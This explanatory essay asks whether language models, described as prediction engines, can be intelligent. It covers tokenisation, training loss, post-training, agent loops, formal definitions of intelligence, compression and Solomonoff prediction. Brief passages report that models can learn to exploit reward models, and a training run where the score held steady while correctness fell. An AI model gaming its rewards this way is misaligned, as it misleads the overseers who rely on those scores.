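# Can a prediction engine be intelligent? What language-model errors show

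## What does it mean to call a language model a prediction engine?

A language model is a neural network, trained on a large amount of text, that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of the text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and so do coding agents that edit files and run programs. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text. Many people conclude that the finished product is a prediction engine, a system whose work is to predict, and that no amount of refinement will make it intelligent. Others reply that predicting text well enough would take intelligence, or that the products people now use do more than predict.

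Both sides of the debate over whether a prediction engine can be intelligent cite its mistakes. When an agent deletes the wrong folder, one side sees proof that it never understood folders, and the other sees a slip that a competent person might make. Settling the debate, and deciding what such mistakes can prove, takes some knowledge of how language models work.

### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

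Before text reaches a language model, software cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model receives these numbers rather than letters or words. The cuts often ignore meaning. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) give the example of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, for which "metaphysics" is cut into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The older GPT-3 received "940" as one token but "941" as two, "9" and "41", and they think this quirk largely explains why models of that period had trouble with longer sums. A mistake can therefore start with how the text was cut, before the network has computed anything.

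The network takes the sequence of tokens and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so every probability is positive and they add up to 1. Together they form the probability distribution over the next token. This distribution depends on all the text in the model's input, which can run to thousands of tokens, because a mechanism called attention lets the network give weight to any earlier token.

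Training requires a measure of how well the model's probability distribution predicted the next token. Suppose a document contains the words "The glass fell off the table and", followed by "shattered" (treated here as one token). If the model gave "shattered" a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, the negative natural logarithm of p. The loss is 0.51 when p = 0.6, 4.61 when p = 0.01, and zero when p = 1. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the billions of changeable numbers inside it, very slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over an enormous number of passages. The first stage of training consists entirely of this process, called next-token prediction.

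Because of the logarithm, an overconfident model has a higher average loss. Suppose that in texts of this kind "shattered" follows 60 per cent of the time and "broke" the other 40. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67. A model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a lower loss when "shattered" follows, but its loss is 2.30 when "broke" does, and its average is 0.98. The average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies. The loss therefore measures how well the model has estimated what people write. Truth affects the loss only so far as people write true things, so where a false sentence usually follows some phrase, the false sentence has the lower loss.

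To turn the network's probability distribution into text, the software around the network picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again, with its weights unchanged, on the longer sequence. The software can take the most probable token every time, or it can sample, which means drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. Developers often adjust these probabilities with a setting called temperature. For example, a temperature of 0.5 changes the probabilities of three candidate tokens from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the most probable token is drawn more often.

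Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, insists on distinguishing the learned distribution from any particular sample. This distinction also matters for learning from errors. A wrong sentence may be an unlucky draw from a distribution that favoured the right answer, or it may be the model's most likely output. Nobody can tell which from the sentence alone, but running the same prompt a hundred times would help.

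### From base model to assistant

A base model is a model trained only on next-token prediction. It continues whatever text it is given, including questions. Verma (2026) notes in *What Broke & Why* that a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may produce "What is the capital of Germany?", because quiz questions tend to come in lists. The journalist Kelsey Piper tried something similar with GPT-2, a small and now very old base model, for *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026). She typed "who was the president in 1880" and got an invented history of a president who resigned under fire. The answer sounds like a textbook because GPT-2 was trained only to continue text plausibly.

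Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts paired with good responses and train the model on them. The training objective is almost the same as in pretraining. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, gives the formulas for both stages, and each adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. In instruction tuning, the sum covers only the response, and the model uses the prompt as context. The model is still learning to predict text, but the text is now responses to prompts.

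Reinforcement learning does change the measure. The model writes a complete response, and training uses a score for that response instead of a correct next token from a document. Training makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more probable and those of low-scoring ones less probable.

Scores can come from human preferences. According to Millière and Buckner, people rank several responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to estimate those rankings. Developers then train the language model against the reward model's scores. This stage optimises the expected score of the language model's own responses, often with corrections. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for post-training, subtracted a penalty that grew with length to encourage concise answers. The companies that build the best-known assistants still use human judges. Anthropic's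 *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists preference selection among the jobs of the company's hired workers. Anthropic also has Claude models rank possible responses, as material for training later versions.

The other source of scores is a program that checks the result, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches or whether code passes its tests. *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) gives the objective as maximising the expected value of r(x, y), where x is a problem, y is a response the model has produced, and r is the checker's verdict on the pair. For the problem 17 × 23, instruction tuning would raise the probability of each token in one written-out solution. Reinforcement learning with a checker can give a score of 1 to every response that ends in 391, however it got there, and 0 to all the rest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the reasoning of the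 company's models to reinforcement learning, through which they learn to produce a long chain of thought before answering, try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) credits the checker with removing the reward model, which a language model can learn to exploit during training. That is an advantage, but a checker can still test for the wrong thing. In one of Verma's own runs, the training score held steady at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent.

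The order of these stages varies. Verma describes the usual sequence as instruction tuning, then preferences, then checkable tasks. *Rufus-Air* ends with preferences, and the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that went through most of its mathematics and coding training before any preference rewards.

### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program called the harness builds a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model produces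 a message with no tool request. A single user request can lead to hundreds of rounds.

Suppose a user asks an agent to rename draft.txt to final.txt.

1. The model writes a command that lists the files in the folder.
2. The harness runs it and appends the result, which shows draft.txt, notes.txt and a file already called final.txt.
3. The model now has that listing in its input. It can write a command that first moves the old final.txt out of the way, or put a question to the user, or write the plain rename command, which on many systems would overwrite the old file without warning.
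4. If the model wrote a command, the harness runs it and appends whatever comes back, and the model continues from there.

At every step the model still takes in tokens and outputs a distribution over the next one. In its first training, the next word of the document was "shattered" whatever the model had guessed. But in the loop, the model's output changes the folder, and the changed folder determines what the model receives next. Choosing well at step 3 seems to require some forecast of what the command will do, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun complains that agents built on language models cannot make one.

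### Three claims in one phrase

"It is just a prediction engine" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

Calling a language model a prediction engine can mean that training it to predict text gave it its abilities. This is fully true of a base model. For a deployed model, it describes the first stage of training and also instruction tuning, where the text to predict consists of example responses. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which trains the model using a score for each whole response.

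Calling a language model a prediction engine can also be a claim about its output format, that the system repeatedly emits a probability distribution over the next token. This is true of the models described here at every stage, including the agent with its file commands. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan as saying that "it is an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does". They accept this as a description of the engineering but dispute that LLMs are just next-token predictors.

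We can infer less than one might expect from the fact that a language model outputs next-token probabilities. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of any text equals the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. Any way of writing, whether a novelist's or a random generator's, can therefore be described as a series of next-token distributions, though computing them may be very hard. "Prediction" may also no longer be the right word for these probabilities after reinforcement learning. In a base model, they estimate how a document will continue. After reinforcement learning, they are closer to the chances that the system will do one thing or another. Piper holds that this makes the system something other than a predictor, while a reader replied under her article that fine-tuning only shifts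 the distribution of predictions.

Calling a language model a prediction engine can also be a claim about what happens inside it, and arguments about intelligence depend mostly on this claim. Piper quotes the critic Tyler Austin Harper, who wrote that language models work "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about which word comes next. On this reading, the network has learned which words tend to occur together, and nothing in it deserves to be called reasoning or understanding.

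That may be true, but it does not follow from the training task or the output format. The loss depends only on the probability the network gave to the right token, so a network that has stored the line "17 + 25 = 42" and a network that has some way of adding can get the same loss on that line. *Predictive Minds* (2023) points to a school of thought that treats the trained model as distinct from the process that trained it and not bound to share its objective. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a comparison with people, who can do algebra even though evolution shaped them for reproduction. Millière and Buckner call the faulty inference the Redescription Fallacy. It is like arguing that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. They say a critic must also give evidence that a system fitting the description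 cannot have the capacity in question.

A bad argument against reasoning in the network is also no evidence that the network reasons. Evidence has to come from looking inside the network, which is difficult, or from its behaviour, including its mistakes. If the agent in the example overwrites final.txt, the network may not have represented what the command would do. It may also have represented this, but sampling picked the wrong command anyway. Or training may have rewarded finished tasks without ever checking what happened to the other files.

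## What would a system have to do to count as intelligent?

Whether an agent that overwrites final.txt lacks intelligence depends partly on how intelligence is defined, and researchers have never agreed on a definition. When two dozen prominent psychologists offered definitions in 1986, their answers all differed somewhat, as Chollet notes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). The definitions that matter most for language models concern what a system achieves, how efficiently it learns, how well it predicts, or how it produces its behaviour.

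A weather-forecasting program is a good test of these definitions because it is clearly a prediction engine. Suppose one takes in the morning's measurements of temperature, pressure and wind, and predicts the probability of rain in every town for each of the next ten days more accurately than any meteorologist. It does nothing else, not even issue warnings, and its code stays the same however its forecasts turn out.

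### Achieving goals

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, defined intelligence in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes strength and money, which also help people get what they want. McCarthy thought that people, many animals and some machines have intelligence of varying kinds and degrees, so he rejected the yes-or-no question of whether a machine is intelligent. He would call programs "somewhat intelligent" if they perform impressively using only well-understood mechanisms.

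The weather program might fit that description if it has a goal. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton* summarises an essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton asks whether a thermostat has a goal. Sutton adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a goal when treating it as having one is a useful way to understand its behaviour. A chess program's next move is easier to guess if we assume it is trying to win. Assuming a goal helps much less with the weather program, because studying the weather is a better way to guess its next forecast.

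Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the idea of achieving goals into mathematics. They had collected some seventy definitions and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." In their framework an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The reward takes the place of instructions, much as a treat does with a dog. An agent is anything that fixes a probability for each possible action, given everything that has happened so far. Its universal intelligence is

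Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

- π (pi) is the agent, and Υ (upsilon) is its score.
- μ (mu) is an environment. The sum Σ runs over every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(μ,π) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen reference computer.
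- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the data. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone says 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

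The weights heavily penalize specialists. If only three environments existed, with shortest descriptions of 3, 5 and 20 bits, their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and roughly one in a million. A specialist that earned the full reward in the 20-bit environment and nothing elsewhere would score about 0.000001. A crude learner that earned half the reward in each of the two simpler environments and nothing in the third would score 0.078.

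Legg and Hutter draw the same conclusion about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. They rank it below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats the best one. The weather program would do no better. It excels in an environment where each forecast is an action rewarded for accuracy, but that environment is complex, so it has a tiny weight in the overall score, and the program is useless in almost all the others.

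To score well, a prediction engine would therefore have to cope with many kinds of environments and act in them. Legg and Hutter criticise tests that consist only of predicting sequences, because they think success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". In one of their examples, an agent on a playground slide can rest at the bottom for a small reward each turn, or climb for no reward and collect a much larger one on the way down. An agent that looks only one turn ahead will stay at the bottom.

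A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. It weighs every environment it might be in by how simple the environment is and how well it fits the history so far. It then works out what could follow from each available action and takes the one with the highest expected reward. Most of this is prediction, but AIXI is an agent because it predicts the results of its own possible actions and has a rule for choosing among them.

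No computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as only asymptotically computable, which makes it awkward to turn into a practical test. The ranking of two agents can also depend on the choice of reference computer. Legg and Hutter say they do not know how well a human would score, since much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses.

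The weights are also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without that appeal, the complexity of the one environment the weather program has mastered would no longer lower its score. The program would still fail in nearly every other environment, so its low score does not depend much on this dispute.

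### Learning new skills

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a task can demonstrate intelligence only if the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range. He thinks performance on other tasks is the wrong measure, because developers can make a system as skilled as they like at a given task by adding training data or building in knowledge of the task. We take a strong human chess player to be intelligent because nobody is born knowing chess, so the player must have used some general ability to learn it, but a chess program may have no such ability.

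François Chollet's "On the Measure of Intelligence" defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience of the tasks, and how much the situations it must finally handle differ from those it has met. Suppose two systems know equally little about an unfamiliar card game, and one learns to play it well after twenty hands while the other needs twenty million. By this definition the first is more intelligent, even though both now play equally well.

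The 2026 survey *On the universal definition of intelligence* connects this idea with everyday judgements about children, observing that people are more inclined to call a child gifted for learning quickly than for knowing many facts.

Chollet's formal definition of intelligence separates an intelligent system from the skill programs it generates. During training, the intelligent system produces a skill program, receives feedback on how that program responded to a situation, updates itself and produces another. During evaluation, the last skill program responds to new situations without the intelligent system. For neural networks that play games, Chollet treats the algorithm that builds and trains the network as the intelligent system and the finished network as a skill program.

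By this reasoning, the weather program is a skill program, and its accuracy is not direct evidence of intelligence. We could instead assess the process that produced it. If it took decades of worldwide records to produce skill at a single task, that process was not very efficient.

A language model with fixed weights also looks like a skill program, but it can pick up an invented word or an unfamiliar notation from a few examples in its input. One could call this a skill program using its working memory, which Chollet's scheme allows, or one could treat the model and its input together as a system that is learning. On the second reading, a prediction engine would count as intelligent to the extent that it turned a few examples into skill at tasks its training had not prepared it for. This is hard to check because the training text is so large that few tasks are certainly new.

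Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, with this problem in mind. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The only prior knowledge needed is what humans seem to have from birth or soon after, for example that objects persist and that small numbers can be added.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems pass trivially, while Chollet's may be so tight that the benchmark only measures aptitude for one class of puzzle. Chollet offers his definition as a useful guide for research, not as the one true definition.

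Legg and Hutter argue against making efficient use of computing resources part of the definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they say, we would not call it more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. Chollet's definition is about efficient use of experience, and Legg and Hutter point out that their own measure also favours agents that learn quickly from data. They differ from Chollet over skill a system already has. A system that could handle every environment from the start would have a very high Υ, however it came by its abilities, whereas Chollet would want to know how much of that ability someone had built in.

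### Prediction as intelligence

Several theories treat prediction as central to intelligence. The engineer Jeff Hawkins proposed one, the memory-prediction theory, in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*. He argued that the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, stores sequences of patterns and constantly uses them to predict what will come next. If somebody moved the handle of your front door by a few centimetres, you would notice as soon as you reached for it, because your hand would not feel what your brain had predicted. In Hawkins's view, prediction makes a brain intelligent, and clever behaviour is only a sign of that intelligence.

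Predictive processing, a family of theories in neuroscience and philosophy, holds that the brain contains a layered model of the causes of its sensations. Each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, which passes back the prediction error, the difference between the predicted and actual activity. The brain gives more weight to errors from signals it estimates to be reliable, so in fog, for example, it relies less on vision. Higher layers model large-scale, slowly changing features of the world, while lower layers model smaller, faster-changing ones.

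The brain can reduce a prediction error in two ways. It can revise the prediction, which is roughly what happens in perception, or it can act to make the prediction come true. Body temperature control illustrates the second way. The hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, compares signals from temperature-sensitive neurons with a set value, which one can regard as a prediction of the temperature. When the signals differ from the set value, the body shivers or sweats until they match.

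Predictive processing is a theory of how brains work, and it doesn't follow that anything else that predicts is intelligent. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, makes that further claim in *What is Intelligence?* (2025). He writes that nobody expected an excellent next-word predictor to turn out to be a real AI, and that this seemingly happened in 2021 with LaMDA, a Google language model. Poggio Lab, a research group at MIT, summarises the book's thesis as follows: intelligence is prediction, whatever the predictor is made of, and language models are genuinely intelligent.

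If accurate prediction is enough, the weather program is intelligent, at least about the weather, and more so than the meteorologists it outperforms. But Agüera y Arcas's own definition may be more demanding. *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (Harvard Gazette, 2025) reports that he views intelligence as the ability to predict and influence the future. The program predicts the weather but doesn't influence it. It also never compares yesterday's forecast with what fell and corrects itself, which is basic to predictive processing. Engineers could add that step fairly easily, but giving the program influence over the weather would be harder.

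Some philosophers and cognitive scientists ask for still more. They hold that biological intelligence consists in accurate prediction that serves adaptive control, which means keeping a body alive and working as its surroundings change. Mistakes waste an animal's energy. They count a prediction as accurate if it is correct on average and specific enough to act on. The animal must also be able to carry it over from one situation to another. New Caledonian crows use tools to get food out of crevices, and in one experiment a crow that had no suitable tool bent a wire into a hook. To do this, a crow has to recognise something familiar in a new problem and then work out the details.

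The weather program controls nothing, so it fails this standard. Oddly, a thermostat comes closer, because it registers the difference from a set value and acts to reduce it. Supporters of the view can reply that intelligence also requires carrying something over to new situations, which a thermostat does not do.

They are also doubtful about language models, which they describe as turning an input into an output and then doing nothing. That description fits a single run of the network better than the agent loop, in which the results of commands come back as input. Even so, an agent has no body to maintain and isn't harmed when a command fails. Whether that matters depends on whether needing to maintain a body and avoid harm is part of intelligence or only the reason animals evolved it.

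### The right inner process

A system could satisfy all the definitions so far without anyone having examined how it works. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* says that definitions of AI in terms of behaviour "duck the question" of whether the machine really has intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block defends psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not at all.

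His main example is a machine that finds its replies in an enormous stored table of conversations, but a simpler example makes the same point. Jones plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we know this, his moves are no evidence of his intelligence, because the intelligence behind them is the grandmasters'.

Block allows that a machine could be intelligent without working as people do. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved like us but had very different psychological mechanisms. His condition excludes only processing that lacks what he calls "richness". He suggests that richness may have to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but admits he cannot say much more.

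Another of Block's examples resembles weather forecasting. A computer starts with the position, velocity and charge of every particle in your body, calculates how they will all move, and uses the result to control a robot. The robot would do whatever you would have done, including philosophy. Block thinks the computer would not be intelligent, because it would be calculating the paths of particles to mimic someone doing philosophy.

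The weather program could also work in several ways. It might solve the equations that govern moving air, find the most similar day in its records and copy what followed, or run a neural network trained on those records. Its forecasts might be equally good in each case, but for Block, accuracy would not decide whether the program was intelligent. By "intelligent" he means something like having thought or reason, and neither solving equations nor copying an old record seems to involve any. To judge the neural network, we would have to find out what it had learned to do. The same is true of a language model. To count as intelligent, it would have to produce its predictions by a sufficiently rich process, though it is unclear exactly what would be rich enough.

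*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block in a philosophy journal, argues that the fault in his conversation machine lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner process. If so, the example does not show that inner processes matter. Legg and Hutter also resist Block's conclusion. They say that an agent with a very high Υ can solve a huge range of problems, and they "simply do not care" whether it uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table.

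In an essay published alongside the book, Agüera y Arcas (2025) quotes the philosopher John Searle's remark that nobody expects a computer simulation of a storm to "leave us all wet". Agüera y Arcas replies that some things are defined by what they do. A cochlear implant that turns sound into the right nerve signals does the job of an inner ear, whatever it is made of. The dispute is therefore about whether intelligence is more like wetness or more like hearing. A weather program illustrates the difference, since it produces a real forecast without producing a real storm.

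None of these definitions requires consciousness, which is having experiences, such as feeling cold. A system could in principle reach goals or learn quickly without feeling anything, and a creature could feel pain without being clever. Understanding is harder to separate from intelligence. In one sense, understanding rain means being able to explain it and answer new questions about it, which tests of ability can measure. Searle means a grasp of meaning that a system might lack even if it behaved perfectly. Legg and Hutter respond that if understanding affects performance in any well-defined situation, Υ already measures it in part, and that if it has no measurable effect, the word's meaning is unclear. Someone who agrees with Searle can still accept that the system has the ability in question. We can therefore take up the rest of the debate about prediction engines without first deciding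 whether language models are conscious.

### Is the term too vague to use?

Depending on the definition, the weather program is somewhat intelligent, hardly intelligent, the wrong kind of thing to assess, intelligent about the weather, or unintelligent because of how it works. The word "intelligent" itself may be at fault. The linguist Emily Bender makes a similar criticism of the term "artificial intelligence". In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She says it began as a marketing term in a grant proposal, and people now apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, match photographs of faces or generate text. Using one name for them all, she argues, creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn anything. Attempts at a general definition rely on human intelligence, which Bender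 considers an ill-defined concept with roots in race science.

Legg and Hutter report wide agreement that the standard tests of human intelligence, properly used, all measure approximately the same thing, give stable results for a person over time, and predict academic performance. They recognise that this does not help much with machines, because a program could pass an IQ test using tricks specific to IQ questions and be nearly useless at anything else.

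A vague word can still have clear cases. Nobody can say how many grains of sand make a heap, but a truckload is a heap and three grains are not. Similarly, Block argues that we could reject a definition of "life" that implied paper clips are alive, even if we had no better definition. A person who can learn a trade is intelligent and a paper clip is not, and a definition of intelligence that denied either would be bad.

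Clear cases answer the charge of vagueness, but they don't resolve Bender's other objection, that people mean different things by the same term. She is right that a discussion of AI without a working definition risks incoherence. She is also right that success in one technology, such as weather prediction, is no evidence about another, such as chatbots, just because both are called AI. Her description of these technologies as separate, purpose-built systems fits a weather program well but current language models less well, since a single model can translate a letter, write a program and explain how a protein folds.

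Language models, like the weather program, fall between the clear cases. It is more useful to ask which of the conditions they meet: whether they reach goals in many environments, learn new skills from little experience, predict well enough to control what happens, and work by a suitable internal process. People can investigate each condition even if they never agree on how to use the word "intelligent".

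## Would predicting text well enough require intelligence?

A system that predicted text extremely well might have to meet several of these conditions at once. The best-known argument for this comes from Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI. In 2023, when he was its chief scientist, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that a system trained to predict what people write could match people but perhaps never surpass them. Sutskever disagreed, saying that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" behind the token. He argued that people write as they do because of their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a network that predicted their writing well enough would have learned a good deal about them. If asked, it might then be able to extrapolate to what someone with far more insight than any real person would do.

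Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, the example of a detective novel with a complicated plot (*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023, a transcript edited by Alan D. Thompson). On the last page, the detective gathers everybody together and names the criminal. Sutskever argued that predicting that name well takes an understanding of the story.

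His argument can be set out like this:

1. What people write depends on facts about the world and on their own reasoning.
2. At some points in a text, a system can give the right token a high probability only if it has worked out those facts or done equivalent reasoning.
3. Predicting text well enough includes predicting well at those points.
4. Doing this for everything people write about takes understanding and intelligence.

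Therefore, any system that predicts text well enough is intelligent.

One can doubt the second premise, because a model might name the murderer without following the clues. Its training data may include a review that gives away the ending, or it may have learned that the first person arrested is usually innocent. But these shortcuts would fail on a new, carefully plotted novel, and the argument depends only on there being some texts of that kind.

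The answer depends heavily on what "well enough" means. Suppose a detective novel with five suspects is about to name the murderer. A model that gives each suspect's name a probability of 0.2 has a loss of 1.61 on that token, while a model that gives the murderer's name 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. That is a big improvement on one token, but in a novel of 100,000 tokens it lowers the average loss by only 0.000015. A model could therefore have an excellent average loss without ever solving a murder. For the argument to work, it has to be about prediction close to the best possible, or about the difficult tokens in particular.

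The psychologist Gary Marcus objects that language models cannot understand anything because they lack models of the world. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* sets this objection against Sutskever's claim, but the two don't directly conflict. Marcus was describing existing systems such as GPT-4, while Sutskever's claim is about what would follow if a system predicted text well enough. His claim could be true even if no existing system does.

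### Prediction and compression

Sutskever told Huang that anyone who compresses data really well "must extract all the hidden secrets which exist in it". *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) traces the connection between prediction and compression to papers from 1948 and 1951 by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. To shorten a file without losing anything, you give shorter codes to more likely content. The ideal code for something with probability p has −log₂ p bits, which is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and three bits for 1/8. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) approximates the length of a compressed text by adding up these code lengths for all its tokens. That sum is the training loss in different units, with logarithms to base 2 instead of base e.

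Arithmetic coding compresses a whole text to within a bit or two of the ideal length. The compressor divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens, in proportion to the model's probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual first token, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and so on. If the first token had a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.6, the remaining interval is 0.3 wide. Any number inside the final interval identifies the whole text, and the wider the interval, the fewer digits the number needs. The recipient can recover the tokens by running the same model and making the same divisions.

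A compressor can also be turned into a predictor. If adding a certain letter makes a compressed file three bits longer, the compressor has in effect given that letter a probability of 1/8. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used such probabilities to generate text, images and sound with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program.

They also compared compressors on a billion bytes of Wikipedia. Gzip shrank the text to 32.3 per cent of its size, and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, shrank it to 8.3 per cent. Chinchilla also compressed patches of photographs better than PNG and recorded speech better than FLAC, although those formats are designed for images and sound and Chinchilla was trained mostly on text.

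gzip is in effect a predictor, and nobody thinks it is intelligent, so the equivalence between prediction and compression does little by itself to settle whether prediction requires intelligence. But it suggests why very good prediction might. gzip can shorten a long table of eclipse dates somewhat by encoding repeated digits more compactly, but someone who knows how the Earth and Moon move can replace the table with a short program that calculates it. To shrink the table that far, a compressor would have to infer the orbits or something mathematically equivalent.

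Chinchilla's 8.3 per cent doesn't include the size of the model itself. Model size matters because you could "compress" Wikipedia to a single bit by storing all of Wikipedia in the decompression program. Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and when Delétang and colleagues included this, the compressed size rose to 14,008 per cent of the original. They estimate that such a large model starts to save space only on terabytes of data. Whether a predictor has found regularities or merely stored the answers therefore depends partly on its size relative to the data it predicts.

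### An ideal predictor

In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that can learn any sequence a computer could generate. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, explains the theory. (This is the Hutter of the universal intelligence measure.) The predictor considers every program whose output begins with the data seen so far, and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). For data x, the total weight is

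M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over all such programs p. The probability that the next symbol is a is M(xa) divided by M(x).

Suppose the data is 01010101 and only two programs fit it. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 forever. The other is 15 bits long and prints 01 four times, then only 1s. The shorter program has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight, so the predictor gives 0 a 32/33 chance of coming next. If a 1 comes instead, the predictor rules out the shorter program.

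Solomonoff proved that this predictor makes only a limited amount of error in total. In Hutter's version, and leaving aside a constant,

Σ E[hₜ] ≤ K(μ) ln 2.

- μ is the process that really generates the data, and K(μ) is the length in bits of its shortest description.
- hₜ is the error at step t. For each possible next symbol, take the square roots of the predicted and the true probability, subtract one from the other and square the result, then add up the results. The error is 0 if the probabilities agree. It is 0.8 if the true probabilities of two symbols are 0.9 and 0.1 and the predictor has them the wrong way round.
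- E is the average over all the sequences the process might generate.

The sum on the left covers infinitely many predictions, but the right-hand side is a fixed number. If 1,000 bits are enough to describe the process, the total error never exceeds 693. Over a billion symbols, the average error is then less than one millionth.

This bound can be far too high. Hutter imagines a sequence that keeps repeating one image with a complexity of about a million bits. The bound allows roughly a million errors, but a predictor has almost nothing left to learn after the first image. A second theorem addresses this by bounding future errors by how much about the process is still unknown given the data so far.

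If a computer could in principle simulate people and their surroundings, Solomonoff's predictor would eventually predict what people write about as well as someone who knew the whole process. This gives Sutskever's argument some support, but the theorem is about probabilities, and two programs can produce the same probabilities by different methods. If some short program imitated the results of human reasoning without doing anything like reasoning, the predictor would give it a high weight. No computer can run this predictor exactly, either. Hutter offers it as a gold standard that practical methods can only approximate crudely, and he concedes that its predictions from very little data can be arbitrary because they depend on the choice of reference computer.

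### From prediction to action

Even Solomonoff's predictor doesn't act on its predictions. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, distinguishes passive settings from active ones. Taking an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so deciding whether to take one requires only a forecast. But the wrong treatment can kill a patient, so a doctor needs to know what each treatment would do.

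AIXI, the agent with the highest possible universal intelligence, extends Solomonoff's method to active settings. At step k it takes the action

aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)).

This formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum covers every program q that fits the history, as before, but these programs take the agent's actions as input and print the resulting observations and rewards. The bracket adds up the rewards from now until the final step m. In the remaining part, Σ and max alternate until the last step, with each Σ averaging over what the environment might send back and each max picking the best action.

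In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) names learning and planning as AIXI's two key elements. He reports that an approximation of AIXI learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

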